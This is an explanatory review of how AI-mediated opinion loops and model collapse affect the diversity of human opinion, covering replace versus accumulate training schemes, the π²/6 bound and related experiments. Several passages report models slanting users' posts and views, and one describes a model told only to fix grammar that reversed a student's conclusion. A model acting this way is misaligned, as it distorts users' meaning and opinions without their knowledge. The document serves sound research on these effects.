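# Can Independent Human Sources Keep Opinion Diverse When AI Learns from People It Influences?

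## What is an AI-mediated opinion loop, and what counts as an independent source?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from enormous collections of mostly human text. These collections contain many opinions on topics such as abortion, nuclear power and whether schools should let pupils use AI, and a model learns those opinions along with grammar. It passes some of them on when people ask it questions or have it rewrite their text. Some of what those people write afterwards ends up online, where developers collect text to train the next model.

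In an AI-mediated opinion loop, a model learns views from people, influences people's views, and then learns again, usually as a newer version, from what they write. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, compare this loop to an echo chamber and suspect that it narrows the range of beliefs people hold. How much it can narrow that range may depend on what else is in the training data, particularly text from people the models have not influenced.

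### One turn of the loop

People post different opinions about AI in schools. Some say it will rescue struggling pupils, some say it will ruin them, and many are lukewarm. A developer collects these posts with the rest of the web and uses them for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across billions of sentences. Communications of the ACM gives the example of a model learning how often "president" goes with "Obama" and how often with "Trump". In the same way, the model learns how often a sentence about AI in the classroom ends in praise and how often in complaint. In post-training, which follows, people or other models rate the model's answers, developers add curated examples of good ones, and the model shifts towards what the ratings and examples favour. Opinions can enter at either stage, since raters have views too.

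Then people use the model. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a user who drafts a mild post, "AI might be a useful tool for personalizing the education of students", and clicks a button marked "Improve my post". The model rewrites the post to urge readers to embrace AI and "revolutionize education for every student". The user finds the new version livelier and publishes it. LinkedIn offered a button like this for more than two years before withdrawing it.

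That user is hypothetical, but Tsirtsis and colleagues also looked for the tilt in real models. They had nine models draft or polish posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the author's voice and meaning. They then used text classifiers to score each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the edit. On most topics the edits leaned consistently one way, for example towards gun control and against atheism. Such a lean is called a slant, meaning that the model repeatedly over-produces some views and under-produces others, whereas random error would scatter in both directions. Models from different families leaned in largely similar directions, so switching to another company's chatbot may not help much.

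An assistant can change what a user thinks as well as what the user says. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant configured to argue one side. The assistant shifted both the opinions in these participants' posts and their answers to an attitude survey afterwards. This single online experiment used a deliberately opinionated assistant, so it shows that this link in the loop exists but not how strong it is with ordinary chatbots over years of use.

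The loop closes when a developer collects the posts to train the next model. The lukewarm user now counts as an enthusiast, and so does anyone the livelier post persuaded.

### Model collapse, and two ways of handling old data

Researchers call text that a model generates synthetic data, and the polished post is close to that. If the same user adopts the livelier view and types a post unaided a week later, that post is not synthetic, but it still carries the model's influence. The opinion loop includes this second route of influence, which research on synthetic data mostly leaves out.

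Problems were first reported in loops with no people in them. In 2023 Shumailov and colleagues found that when models learn repeatedly from their predecessors' output, they begin to lose the rare parts of the original data and may end with a distribution that hardly resembles it. Their 2024 paper in *Nature*, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, made the term "model collapse" widely known. Yarin Gal, a co-author, explained to *Communications of the ACM* that any finite batch of generated text will miss some rare items, and an item missing from one batch cannot return in the next.

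"Collapse" has since taken on several meanings. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some researchers use the word for a rise in a model's average error, others for the disappearance of rare content, and others for variety shrinking towards zero. A model can do badly by one definition and tolerably by another, so a claim about collapse means little unless the reader knows which kind the author measured.

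The outcome also depends on what happens to old data. Under a *replace* scheme, each generation of the model learns only from the previous model's output. Under an *accumulate* scheme, developers train each model on the original data plus everything added since. Schaeffer and colleagues criticize many prominent papers for assuming the first scheme, since no serious developer discards all earlier data between models. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist and one of their co-authors, told Communications of the ACM that in practice synthetic text is added to the human text on the web, and the total grows. In the mathematical models, the choice of scheme can determine whether average error grows without limit.

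In an opinion loop, original data is human text that developers collected before any model in the loop had influenced it. Fresh data is human text newly collected for a given generation. Accumulating data keeps the original data in the archive but does not make the fresh data independent.

### Human-written, pre-chatbot, independent

An independent source is a person, community or text whose views and wording developed without influence from the models in the loop. Independence is not the same as human authorship or a date before chatbots (in practice, before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022), though people often use one or the other as a stand-in for it.

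| Text | Human-written? | From before chatbots? | Independent of AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student's opinion essay from 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A 2026 post whose author repeats, in their own words, an argument a chatbot gave them | Yes | No | No |
| A 2026 letter from someone who has met no chatbot arguments, even second-hand | Yes | No | Yes |
| An automatic transcript of an interview with that person | No, though the words are theirs | No | Yes, if it is verbatim |
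| The 2021 essay after a chatbot has "corrected" it | In part | Only the draft | No |

The post in the second row is the difficult case because its author typed every word, so a filter for AI-generated text would not detect the AI's influence. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with an AI assistant shift from retrieving ideas from their own memory to evaluating and elaborating the ideas on the screen. They may therefore write all the words themselves while expressing opinions that are only partly their own.

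The case in the last row is plausible. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had current models revise 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars. One student had concluded that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model instructed to fix only the grammar reversed this, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. An archive that stores the revised essay does not preserve the student's view.

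Independence is also a matter of degree. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot as they pleased. Those who had it generate much of their text produced neutral essays about 69% more often than the group without AI, though part of the gap may reflect who chose to use it that heavily. Participants who used it only lightly, for information or advice, wrote essays much like the control group's.

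Mathematical models of opinion often avoid the question of independence by giving each person an innate opinion, a view the person keeps returning to whatever others say. This anchors opinions within the model, but a real person who first meets a topic through a chatbot may get their innate opinion from it. Even the 2021 student had probably spent years on platforms where recommendation algorithms chose what to show. "Independent" here means free of influence from the language models in the loop, which is narrower and easier to test than freedom from all machine influence.

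### Why independence matters more than volume

Whether a thousand people saying the same thing should count for more than twenty people saying it depends on how they came to say it.

Suppose each of n opinions is a noisy estimate of the same quantity, with variance v (the usual measure of scatter). If the opinions are independent, their errors partly cancel, and the average has variance v/n. If every pair has correlation r, the shared part of the error does not cancel however many opinions one adds, and the variance of the average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) sets this equal to the variance that a smaller, fully independent group would give, and solves for the size of that group:

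effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 opinions and an average correlation of only 0.05, the denominator is 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95, and the effective number is 1,000 / 50.95 = 19.6. The thousand opinions therefore carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. Collecting more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 20 here. The first 100 opinions give an effective number of 16.8, and the next 9,900 add only about three.

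The idea is much older than language models. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and remarked that the upper limits on precision "tend to be remarkably low". Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit them with the formula for that number. The same formula appears in survey statistics, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, takes it from a 1965 work by Kish to measure panels of AI judges. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences for whether one follows from the other, and the study checked their answers against the majority label of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine amounted to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine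 were wrong on 51 of the pairs, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

Avoiding chatbots does not make people independent of one another, because their opinions also correlate for other reasons. Broomell and Budescu report correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 between the forecasts of experts in economic modelling, who share training, data and methods, though some of that agreement comes from experts tracking the same facts. The worry is that the loop adds another common cause, and an unusually broad one, because people who otherwise share neither a profession nor a country use the same few models.

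An AI-mediated loop also hides the fact that its sources depend on each other. In Qiu and colleagues' formal model, users treat the AI's answer as a separate source, although it is based partly on their own earlier beliefs. Users grow more confident when the AI repeats their views, and the AI then learns from that added confidence. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rightly suggests counting the distinct observations behind a set of reports instead of the reports themselves. For example, a post, a summary of it and a chatbot answer that relies on the summary count as one piece of evidence. The paper's tests use small models and synthetic reports with labelled origins, but web text rarely has such labels.

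The 0.05 is an illustration, not a measurement of how much chatbots correlate people's views. The formula applies to averages and assumes that every pair of people is about equally correlated. *The Phases of Hierarchy* gives a case where a majority vote behaves differently. With probability r, everyone copies one shared answer, and the rest of the time each person decides alone. When they decide alone, the majority keeps getting sharper as the group grows, even after the effective number has levelled off.

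### Being in the archive and having weight

Independent opinions help only to the extent that the model gives them weight. Suppose the 1,000 correlated posts are joined by 20 from people outside the loop, uncorrelated with those posts and with each other. If every post counts equally, the effective number rises only from 19.6 to 20.4. If the 20 new posts together get half of the total weight, the effective number for the same archive rises to nearly 40.

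Training weight is a source's share of influence on the trained model, as distinct from its presence in the archive. It depends on how much text the source supplies, how often the developer repeats or filters that text, and how post-training changes the model. Small sources tend to have little weight in large training sets. Meta trained Llama 3, now an old model, on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), according to Schaeffer and colleagues. A local newspaper archive of 15 million tokens would make up one millionth of that, unless the developer repeated it.

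### Diversity is not accuracy

The effective number describes how precisely a group can estimate an average. Contested questions raise a different concern, diversity of opinion, which is how many views survive and in what shares. Diversity is also distinct from accuracy, which is how close the average comes to some truth.

A model can get the average opinion exactly right and still lose diversity. Suppose three in ten people oppose AI in schools, four in ten are undecided and three in ten are in favour. A model that always gives the undecided answer matches the average but loses the other two views. A model could also keep every view on a factual question in its proper share while the average is far from the truth. Diversity depends on how many people hold each view as well as on the number of views. Five views held by 20% each are more diverse than one held by 96% and four held by 1% each,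 although five views survive in both cases.

Much of the theory measures only accuracy or average error. In the formal model in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, people and an AI estimate an unknown number, and the test is whether they converge on the right one. The paper's simulations do track the spread of views, using 100 AI-simulated people with beliefs on topics such as population decline. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that average loss can look stable while a model gets worse on rare cases. A proof that average error stays bounded may therefore be little help in predicting whether a view held by 2% of people survives.

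### The candidate anchors

Three kinds of source might keep opinion in a loop from drifting. Texts from before chatbots are the easiest to identify, because a reliable date is most of the evidence needed, but they grow older every year and don't cover questions that arose later. Offline communities form opinions in conversation, at work or in worship, with little AI involved, and so leave little text for a developer to collect. Experts who work without AI can offer judgement on new questions, but they are hard to identify, even where the rules forbid AI. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an analysis of some 75,000 peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference that prohibits AI-generated reviews. A detector flagged about 21% of them as AI-generated.

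All three could be in every future model's training data and still have almost no effect. The question is whether they keep enough weight in training, as the loop repeats, to preserve the range of views people would hold without the loop.

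## Why does replacing data cause collapse when accumulating it does not?

Most early experiments on model collapse used the replace scheme. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared it with the accumulate scheme in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They proved that in a simple mathematical model, error under accumulation stays below a fixed ceiling, however many generations follow. In experiments with small neural networks, accumulating data made error fall slightly, stay level or rise slowly, while replacing data clearly increased it every time.

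By "collapse" they mean error that keeps getting worse over the generations, although one of their experiments also touches on variety and rare content.

Accumulated data only slows the model's drift and never pulls the model back. The mathematics behind this needs little more than averaging.

### A chain of models that label data for each other

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, worked out such a chain for linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of known quantities. As an illustration, suppose a pollster wants to predict how strongly people support AI in schools from ten facts about each person, such as age and number of children. In the version that Gerstgrasser and colleagues use, the chain runs like this:

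1. There is a true relationship, written w*. It is a list of ten weights, one for each fact.
2. The pollster surveys T people. Each answer is what the true relationship predicts for that person plus random noise, which averages zero and has variance σ².
3. The pollster fits a model by choosing the ten weights that bring its predictions as close as possible to the answers. Because of the noise, these weights miss w* by a little.
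4. The fitted model answers the survey on behalf of the same T people. Each synthetic answer is the model's prediction plus new noise of the same variance.
5. The pollster fits a new model, uses it to produce the next batch of answers, and carries on.

When data is replaced, the new model learns only from the latest batch of synthetic answers, but when data accumulates, it learns from all the batches, real and synthetic, with equal weight.

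Write d for the number of facts and n for the generation, counting the model trained on real answers as generation 1. The test error is the average squared gap, for new people, between the model's predictions and those of the true relationship. For the replace scheme, Dohmatob and colleagues proved that it grows in a straight line:

error (replace) = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

For the accumulate scheme, Gerstgrasser and colleagues obtained

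error (accumulate) = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²)

Both formulas start with the error of the first model, which is trained only on real answers. Replacing data multiplies that error by the number of generations, while accumulating data multiplies it by a sum that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

Schaeffer and colleagues use this same regression to show that whether collapse occurs depends on how it is defined. If collapse means error that grows without limit, replacing data causes it and accumulating data prevents it. If it means any rise above the first model's error, accumulating causes it too. If it means variance shrinking to zero, not even replacing causes it here.

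### How the noise adds up

The first model's weights are w* + e₁, where e₁ is its error. When this model answers the survey, its answers centre on w* + e₁ instead of w*. Under replace, the second model is fitted only to those answers, and their noise adds another error, e₂. Its weights are w* + e₁ + e₂, the third model's are w* + e₁ + e₂ + e₃, and so on. Because the noise in each batch is independent, the expected squared errors add, so the expected squared error after n rounds is n times that after one.

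When data accumulates, the second model learns from two batches of equal size. Both batches cover the same people, so the pooled fit is the average of the fits each batch would give alone. The real answers give w* + e₁ and the synthetic answers give w* + e₁ + e₂, so the pooled fit is w* + e₁ + e₂/2. The same calculation for the third model gives w* + e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3. Generation i supplies 1/i of the pool, so its noise is divided by i. Its contribution to the squared error is divided by i², and the sum of 1/i² converges.

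The mistake e₁ remains in full in every later model. Keeping the real answers does not correct it, nor does it undo e₂/2 once that has entered. On average, each new model equals the previous one, and the growing pool only makes the steps between them smaller. Accumulation therefore slows the model's drift but does not move it back towards w*.

Fresh data from outside the loop can guide estimates toward the true values. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied repeated estimation of the mean and spread of a bell curve, where each new batch mixes real and generated samples and the estimator cannot distinguish them. If every new sample is generated, the expected squared error in the mean never exceeds twice that of the original sample, however large or small the later batches are, but it never falls to zero. The error falls to zero in the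 long run only if enough real samples keep arriving, and any constant fraction of each batch is enough.

"Real" data in that theorem are drawn from the true distribution, without any influence from the model. In an opinion loop, they correspond to fresh data from an independent source.

### More data, or older data?

With σ² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111, the shared factor is 10 / (111 − 10 − 1) = 0.1. After 10 generations, the error is 1.0 if data is replaced, which is as large as the noise in a single person's answer, and 0.155 if data accumulates. After 100 generations, the error is 10 if data is replaced and 0.163 if it accumulates, just under the ceiling of 0.164.

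This comparison doesn't control for dataset size. The tenth model learns from ten batches if data accumulates, but only one if data is replaced. Perhaps accumulating data prevents collapse only because the dataset is larger, not because it includes old data.

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe suggested a control for this to Gerstgrasser and colleagues. The i-th model learns from i batches, as it does under accumulation, but the previous model produces all of them and all older data is discarded. Having i times as much data divides the squared effect of the noise by i, whereas accumulation divides it by i². The error is therefore the shared factor times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows without limit, roughly like the logarithm of n.

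| Generation | Replace | All synthetic, but growing | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.163 |
| Ceiling | none | none | 0.164 |

Keeping the original data therefore matters, and having more data does not substitute for it. The growing scheme's error has no ceiling, but it rises so slowly that it would take more than 12,000 generations to reach the error that plain replacement reaches in ten. Over any number of generations a developer is likely to train, most of the improvement over replacement in this example comes from the extra data, and the rest comes from keeping the old data.

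If the pollster threw away the real answers after fitting the first model but kept every synthetic batch, the error would still have a ceiling, because each new batch would make up a smaller share of the pool. The ceiling would be 0.264 instead of 0.164, since no real answers would dilute the noise in the first synthetic batch. In this setup, any old data slows the drift, but the original data is the most valuable because it is the only batch that has inherited no mistakes from a model.

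### Language models, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the same comparison on neural networks, where no exact formula exists. They used tiny language models, a GPT-2 with 9 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and Llama 2 models with 12 million, 42 million and about 125 million. The original data was TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of short stories at a kindergarten reading level. In each generation, they had the latest model write a new collection of the same size, either replaced the earlier data with it or added it to the earlier data, and then trained a new model from scratch.

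They scored each model by its cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token in test stories. Lower is better.

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulate | Generation 4, replace | Generation 4, all synthetic but growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | – |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | – |
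| Llama 2, 126M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

GPT-2's loss had reached 2.91 by the tenth generation of replacement. That is roughly equivalent to choosing each token from 18 equally likely options, up from six for the first model. The text also became harder to read, and after eight generations of replacement the largest model generated "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant, twice would measure how much she lovedk."

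When data accumulated, the loss fell, which the regression does not predict. This is probably because the later models trained for longer, since one pass through a pool four times the size takes four times as many steps. But longer training alone does not prevent the rise, because the growing control had the same amount of data and its loss still rose. The control also suggests that old data matters more for these networks than for the regression. Growing the synthetic data removes almost two thirds of the rise that replacement causes by generation 4 in the regression, but it removed less than two fifths in GPT-2.

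The researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model produces less likely words. At a low temperature of 0.3, the model mostly produced its most likely words, and replacing data raised the loss to 9.85 by generation 10. Accumulating data still kept the loss at 1.75 by generation 4. The researchers also tested whether a poor first model might have caused the problems in later generations, but training the first model more or less made little difference to the pattern.

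These results are consistent, but they are weak evidence about people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "original data" was itself synthetic, and no human text entered the loop. The experiment shows that a model stays close to its initial data as long as that data stays in the training pool. Stories for small children also contain few contested opinions, and losing one would hardly change the average loss over all tokens. The chains were also short, with losses under accumulation reported only up to the fourth generation.

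The molecule experiment used GeoDiff, a diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules by gradually removing noise from random positions. It started with 40,000 shapes and ran for eight generations. Loss stayed roughly level when data accumulated and rose when data was replaced, but nearly all of that rise came in the first generation trained on synthetic data. The straight-line growth in the regression formula therefore doesn't hold in every case where replacing data does harm.

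#### The faces that lost their glasses

For images, the researchers trained variational autoencoders on CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 photographs of faces. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. It can also create new faces by decoding random codes. Each generation of models produced 163,000 new faces.

When new data replaced the old, the generated faces grew more alike until they were all versions of the same face. When data accumulated instead, the test error still rose with each generation, but much more slowly. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but minor features such as glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear.

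When the researchers gave the accumulate-trained model a real photograph of someone in glasses, it rebuilt the glasses accurately, so it could still represent them. The original photographs were also still in its training data. But the model had stopped producing glasses when generating images from random codes. Gerstgrasser and colleagues suspect that glasses had come to occupy a smaller region of the space of codes, so random codes seldom landed there.

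This is the paper's most worrying result for opinions. A view that 2% of people hold may be more like the glasses than like gender, in that the archive contains it and the model can restate it on request but hardly ever writes it unprompted. The evidence is a visual inspection of faces from one small image model, so it shows that such a loss can happen under accumulation, but not how often.

Other image experiments have also given mixed results. Martínez and colleagues (2023) saw rapid decline even with accumulation, using a different architecture and a much smaller dataset. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, this seems to have happened only when each generation added twice as much synthetic data as the whole pool already held. Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) accumulated data in part of one experiment on faces and concluded that keeping the real data only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser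 and colleagues think the same curve is levelling off, as it would if there were a ceiling. Running the experiment for a few more generations might have shown which interpretation is right.

### How far the π²/6 bound reaches

The bound also holds beyond linear regression. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, proved the same multiple for a broad class of standard statistical models known as exponential families. These include the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions, and also logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes such as whether someone supports a policy.

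Dey and Donoho define efficiency as the fraction of the original data that would, on its own, train an equally accurate model. When data accumulates, efficiency never falls below 6/π², or about 61%. At generation 100, the original data makes up only 1% of the pool, yet the model is about as accurate as one trained on 61% of the original data alone. When each generation's data replaces the last, efficiency at generation 100 is 1%. They note that Awan and Cai had shown in 2020 that fitting a model to another model's output doubles the variance of the estimate, which is the replacement formula at n = 2.

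Dey and Donoho ran logistic regression for 50 generations on four public datasets, including one of Titanic passengers. The loss barely rose when data accumulated and rose much more when data was replaced. In a harder image-classification task, the loss rose in both cases, though more slowly when data accumulated. They lacked the resources to fit those models fully, so the rise does not refute the theorem.

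It is less clear how well this result applies to a real language model. Dey and Donoho point out that the last layer of most modern networks is a form of logistic regression, applied to features that the earlier layers compute. But their theorem assumes that the distribution of those features is known and fixed. Training a new language model also changes the earlier layers, so the distribution may not stay fixed.

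The theorem also describes a limit, in which the number of generations is fixed and the amount of data per generation grows towards infinity. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove a guarantee for finite samples. The model stays close to the truth with high probability if the data per generation grows at least as fast as a certain power of the logarithm of the number of generations, which is very slow. The same sum of 1/i² appears in their proof. Their main condition is smoothness, meaning that a small change in the model's parameters changes its output only a little. They think neural networks mostly meet their conditions, at least approximately.

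Without smoothness, accumulation can fail almost at once. Barzilai and Shamir constructed a family of models in which the true data lies evenly between 0 and 1. The first model learns this almost perfectly but gives a tiny probability to values between 2 and 3, so there is a fair chance that the next batch it generates includes at least one such value. The family also contains models with an extremely sharp spike, and a model with its spike exactly on that value fits the pooled data better than any other. The second model therefore puts substantial probability where no real data exists, even though the pool still contains all the original data. The construction is artificial, as Barzilai and Shamir acknowledge, but it rules out the general claim that keeping the original data always prevents collapse.

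The regression formulas average over many hypothetical runs of the chain, but a society gets only one run. *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis (Ott, 2026), strengthens the results for linear regression and for fitting a bell curve so that they hold with probability one. When data accumulates, almost every individual run settles down. In the regression, it settles at w* plus the noise that entered along the way, so two runs that start from the same truth end in slightly different places.

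### What the proof takes for granted

The regression formulas cover only error from finite samples. Shumailov and colleagues' 2024 paper in *Nature* distinguished this from error caused by a model too limited to express the truth and error caused by imperfect training, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists the same three kinds. The regression avoids the last two because the truth and the model are both weighted sums and the fit is exact.

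Even that requires enough data, because the formulas hold only if each batch contains at least two more people than there are weights to estimate. Below that threshold, Dohmatob and colleagues found, repeated fitting can harm the model even when the synthetic answers contain no noise, because no batch is large enough to pin down every weight. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, report that refitting at first improves the model by averaging out noise in the original labels, then harms it as the model loses more and more of the true signal. In some of their settings, weak patterns fade while strong ones survive. Both papers study chains that discard old data, so they do not show that accumulation fails under these conditions, although its proof does not cover them.

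The noise must also be unbiased, meaning it pushes the model up as often as down, so that the mistakes of different generations can offset one another. If the model is biased, the π²/6 bound no longer holds. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives a related example from the step before fitting, in which a statistician ranks thousands of variables and keeps the most relevant. If the pooled labels rank an irrelevant variable above a relevant one, more data of the same kind only confirms the wrong ranking.

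The target, w*, is also fixed. The people in the pollster's survey never hear the model's answers, so their views cannot change in response. In an opinion loop, people do hear the answers, and the views the model is supposed to track may shift towards them. Opinions also change for good reasons, for example when schools have tried AI and people have seen how it went. Keeping the old data then works against the model's users, because it slows the model's response to the change. If everyone's views changed just before the tenth batch of data came in, and that batch recorded the change perfectly, it would still be only a tenth of the pool, and the model would still give mostly the old answers.

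Finally, the proof assumes that the original data never leaves the pool and that every model trains on the whole pool. At generation 100, the pollster must fit the model to 100 batches, including the real answers. Developers with a fixed training budget may be able to use only part of such a pool, and researchers disagree about whether the original data must then keep a fixed share of the pool to prevent collapse.

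## Must the original data keep a fixed share of training?

When data accumulates in equal batches, the original data makes up only 1/n of the pool at generation n, yet the average error stays below its ceiling. A shrinking share therefore doesn't by itself make the error grow without limit, because each synthetic batch comes from a model that learned from the original data, directly or through earlier models. The hundredth model learns about the original data mostly through these synthetic batches.

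The guarantee no longer applies if a developer can train on only one batch's worth of data. At generation 100, the pollster from the regression example, who surveyed 111 people, would train on about one real answer and 110 synthetic ones. The original data may only need to remain in the pool, or it may need to make up some minimum share of each model's training data.

### Training on a sample of the pool

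Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, tested a scheme in which all data stays in the pool, but each new model trains on a random sample of constant size. They define collapse as performance deteriorating until the model is useless, and they measure performance by loss on real test data.

They compared this scheme with replacement and full accumulation in five settings, including linear regression and the TinyStories pretraining that Gerstgrasser and colleagues had used. In all five, the fixed budget gave a higher loss than full accumulation and a lower one than replacement. Loss usually levelled off under the fixed budget, whereas it typically kept climbing under replacement.

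The simplest setting is a bell curve. A statistician estimates its mean and spread from T samples, draws T new samples from the estimated curve, and repeats. Kazdan and colleagues ran this for 100 generations with T between 10 and 1,000. When new samples replaced the old ones, the estimated mean drifted away from the true mean and the spread shrank towards zero, so this chain collapses in both average error and variety. When all data accumulated, both estimates stabilized. For a one-dimensional curve, the paper gives the exact limits in terms of x = π/√T. The expected variance settles at sin(x)/x of the true variance, and the expected squared error of the mean settles at 1 − sin(x)/x of the true variance.

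| Samples per generation | Variance that remains | Squared error of the mean, relative to the true variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 16% |
| 100 | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.16% |

For large T, the error of the mean is π²/6 times that of the first model, the same multiple as in the regression.

Nobody had proved a comparable limit for the fixed budget when Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025. A rough calculation for the mean alone, with the spread held constant, makes the levelling off plausible. A sample's mean differs a little from the pool's by chance, and the next synthetic batch inherits that difference. But the new batch is one of n + 1 in the pool, so it moves the pool's mean by 1/(n + 1) of the difference. The squared movements shrink roughly like 1/n², so their sum converges. By generation 100, the model's expected squared error is about 2.9 times that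 of the first model, compared with 1.6 times under full accumulation and 100 times under replacement. Only 1% of the sample is original data by then, so limiting average error in this simple case does not require a fixed share.

The second setting, kernel density estimation, does not assume a bell shape. The method places a small bump on every data point and adds them up. On four standard artificial datasets, replacing data raised the loss quickly, while accumulating it kept the loss fairly stable. Accumulating sometimes worked better than training on the real data alone, because the synthetic points filled gaps between the real ones.

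This stability fails if the bumps always have the same width. Each round of copying then smears the data a little further, and Kazdan and colleagues prove that the loss grows without limit even when all the data is kept. Every batch smears the data in the same direction, so the errors cannot cancel as random ones do. The growth is extremely slow, and making the bumps narrower as the data grows, which is normal practice, prevents it.

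For language, they fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset) Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The dataset was HelpSteer2, which has about 12,500 examples of following instructions. Over ten generations, the loss climbed when new data replaced the old, but not when the data accumulated. With a fixed budget, the result was again in between. These models are far larger than the ones trained on TinyStories, but they start each round already pretrained, so the loop puts only part of what they have learned at risk.

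### The number of real examples and their share

A fixed budget reduces both the number of original items a model sees and their share of its training data. Kazdan and colleagues tried to separate these two effects in a single round of fine-tuning, using 128 to 12,000 real examples and up to about 40,000 synthetic ones. The number of real examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation in test loss, and their share alone accounted for 34%. Each still had a significant effect after controlling for the other.

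The effect of synthetic data depended on how much real data there was. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding roughly 1,024 synthetic ones lowered the loss. With more real examples, adding synthetic data almost always raised the loss, and a purely real dataset could beat a mixed one with ten times as many real examples. Synthetic data can therefore do harm by diluting the real data, even when none of it is lost. One round cannot show whether that harm builds up over generations or levels off.

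### An error that more data does not remove

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues argue in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, and that mixing in real data does not fix it unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This seems to contradict the accumulation results.

They use linear regression again, with one important change. The synthetic answers follow a wrong relationship, whose predictions differ from the true ones by an average squared amount c². The developer mixes these answers with real ones and trains once. If the synthetic answers make up a share p of N answers in total, and N is much larger than the number of facts d, then

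error ≈ σ²d/N + p²c²

The first term is the usual effect of noise and shrinks as the data grows, while the second does not depend on N. With σ² = 1, d = 10, c² = 1 and 1% synthetic data, the second term equals 0.0001, and the first falls to the same value at 100,000 answers. Going to a million answers cuts the first to a tenth and leaves the second unchanged. Because p is squared, raising the synthetic share from 1% to 10% makes this floor a hundred times higher.

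Dohmatob and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that larger training sets stop improving the model. They observed this in small networks trained on images of handwritten digits, where the plateau disappeared only as the synthetic share approached zero. With GPT-2 models and children's stories, moderate amounts of good synthetic text slowed the improvement. They expect a plateau there too, but the experiment shows only the slowdown.

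In their theory, weighting the two sources differently does not solve the problem with mixing them. Even a developer who knows exactly which answers are synthetic does best by giving those answers a weight that approaches zero as the data grows.

### Which claims conflict

Schaeffer and colleagues object to how people interpret results about the share of real data. They point to a theorem by Bertrand and colleagues (2023), under which average loss stays bounded if the real share stays above some positive level and certain other conditions hold. The theorem shows that a constant share is sufficient under those conditions, but not that it is necessary. It also assumes that each model starts from its predecessor's parameters, and Schaeffer and colleagues know of no frontier model trained that way. The accumulation proofs do not require a constant share, though some require that the output of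 synthetic data not grow too fast.

None of this contradicts the formula in *Strong Model Collapse*. Its error floor, p²c², is bounded because it rises only to c² when the synthetic share p reaches 100%. One side uses "collapse" for a permanent error and the other uses it only for an error that grows forever, so both can be right about the same regression.

They make different assumptions about the errors in synthetic data. In the pollster's chain, a model's mistakes are random errors from sampling. If the pollster surveys ten times as many people, the first model's squared error falls to about a tenth, and the synthetic answers improve too. Dohmatob and colleagues instead hold the mismatch c² constant however much data the developer collects, which is how a consistent slant would behave. The output of a real language model presumably contains both kinds of error, and no theorem can determine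 the proportion. In the fine-tuning experiment, synthetic data did harm once real examples were plentiful, which is some evidence that the slant is not negligible.

*Strong Model Collapse* implies that developers should remove nearly all synthetic data, but Schaeffer and colleagues think that ordinary practice, which keeps old data and filters new data for quality, already avoids the worst outcomes. They are optimistic only about average loss, since they also forecast that models will lose some rare content, though they do not estimate how much or how fast.

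### How heavily to weight fresh data

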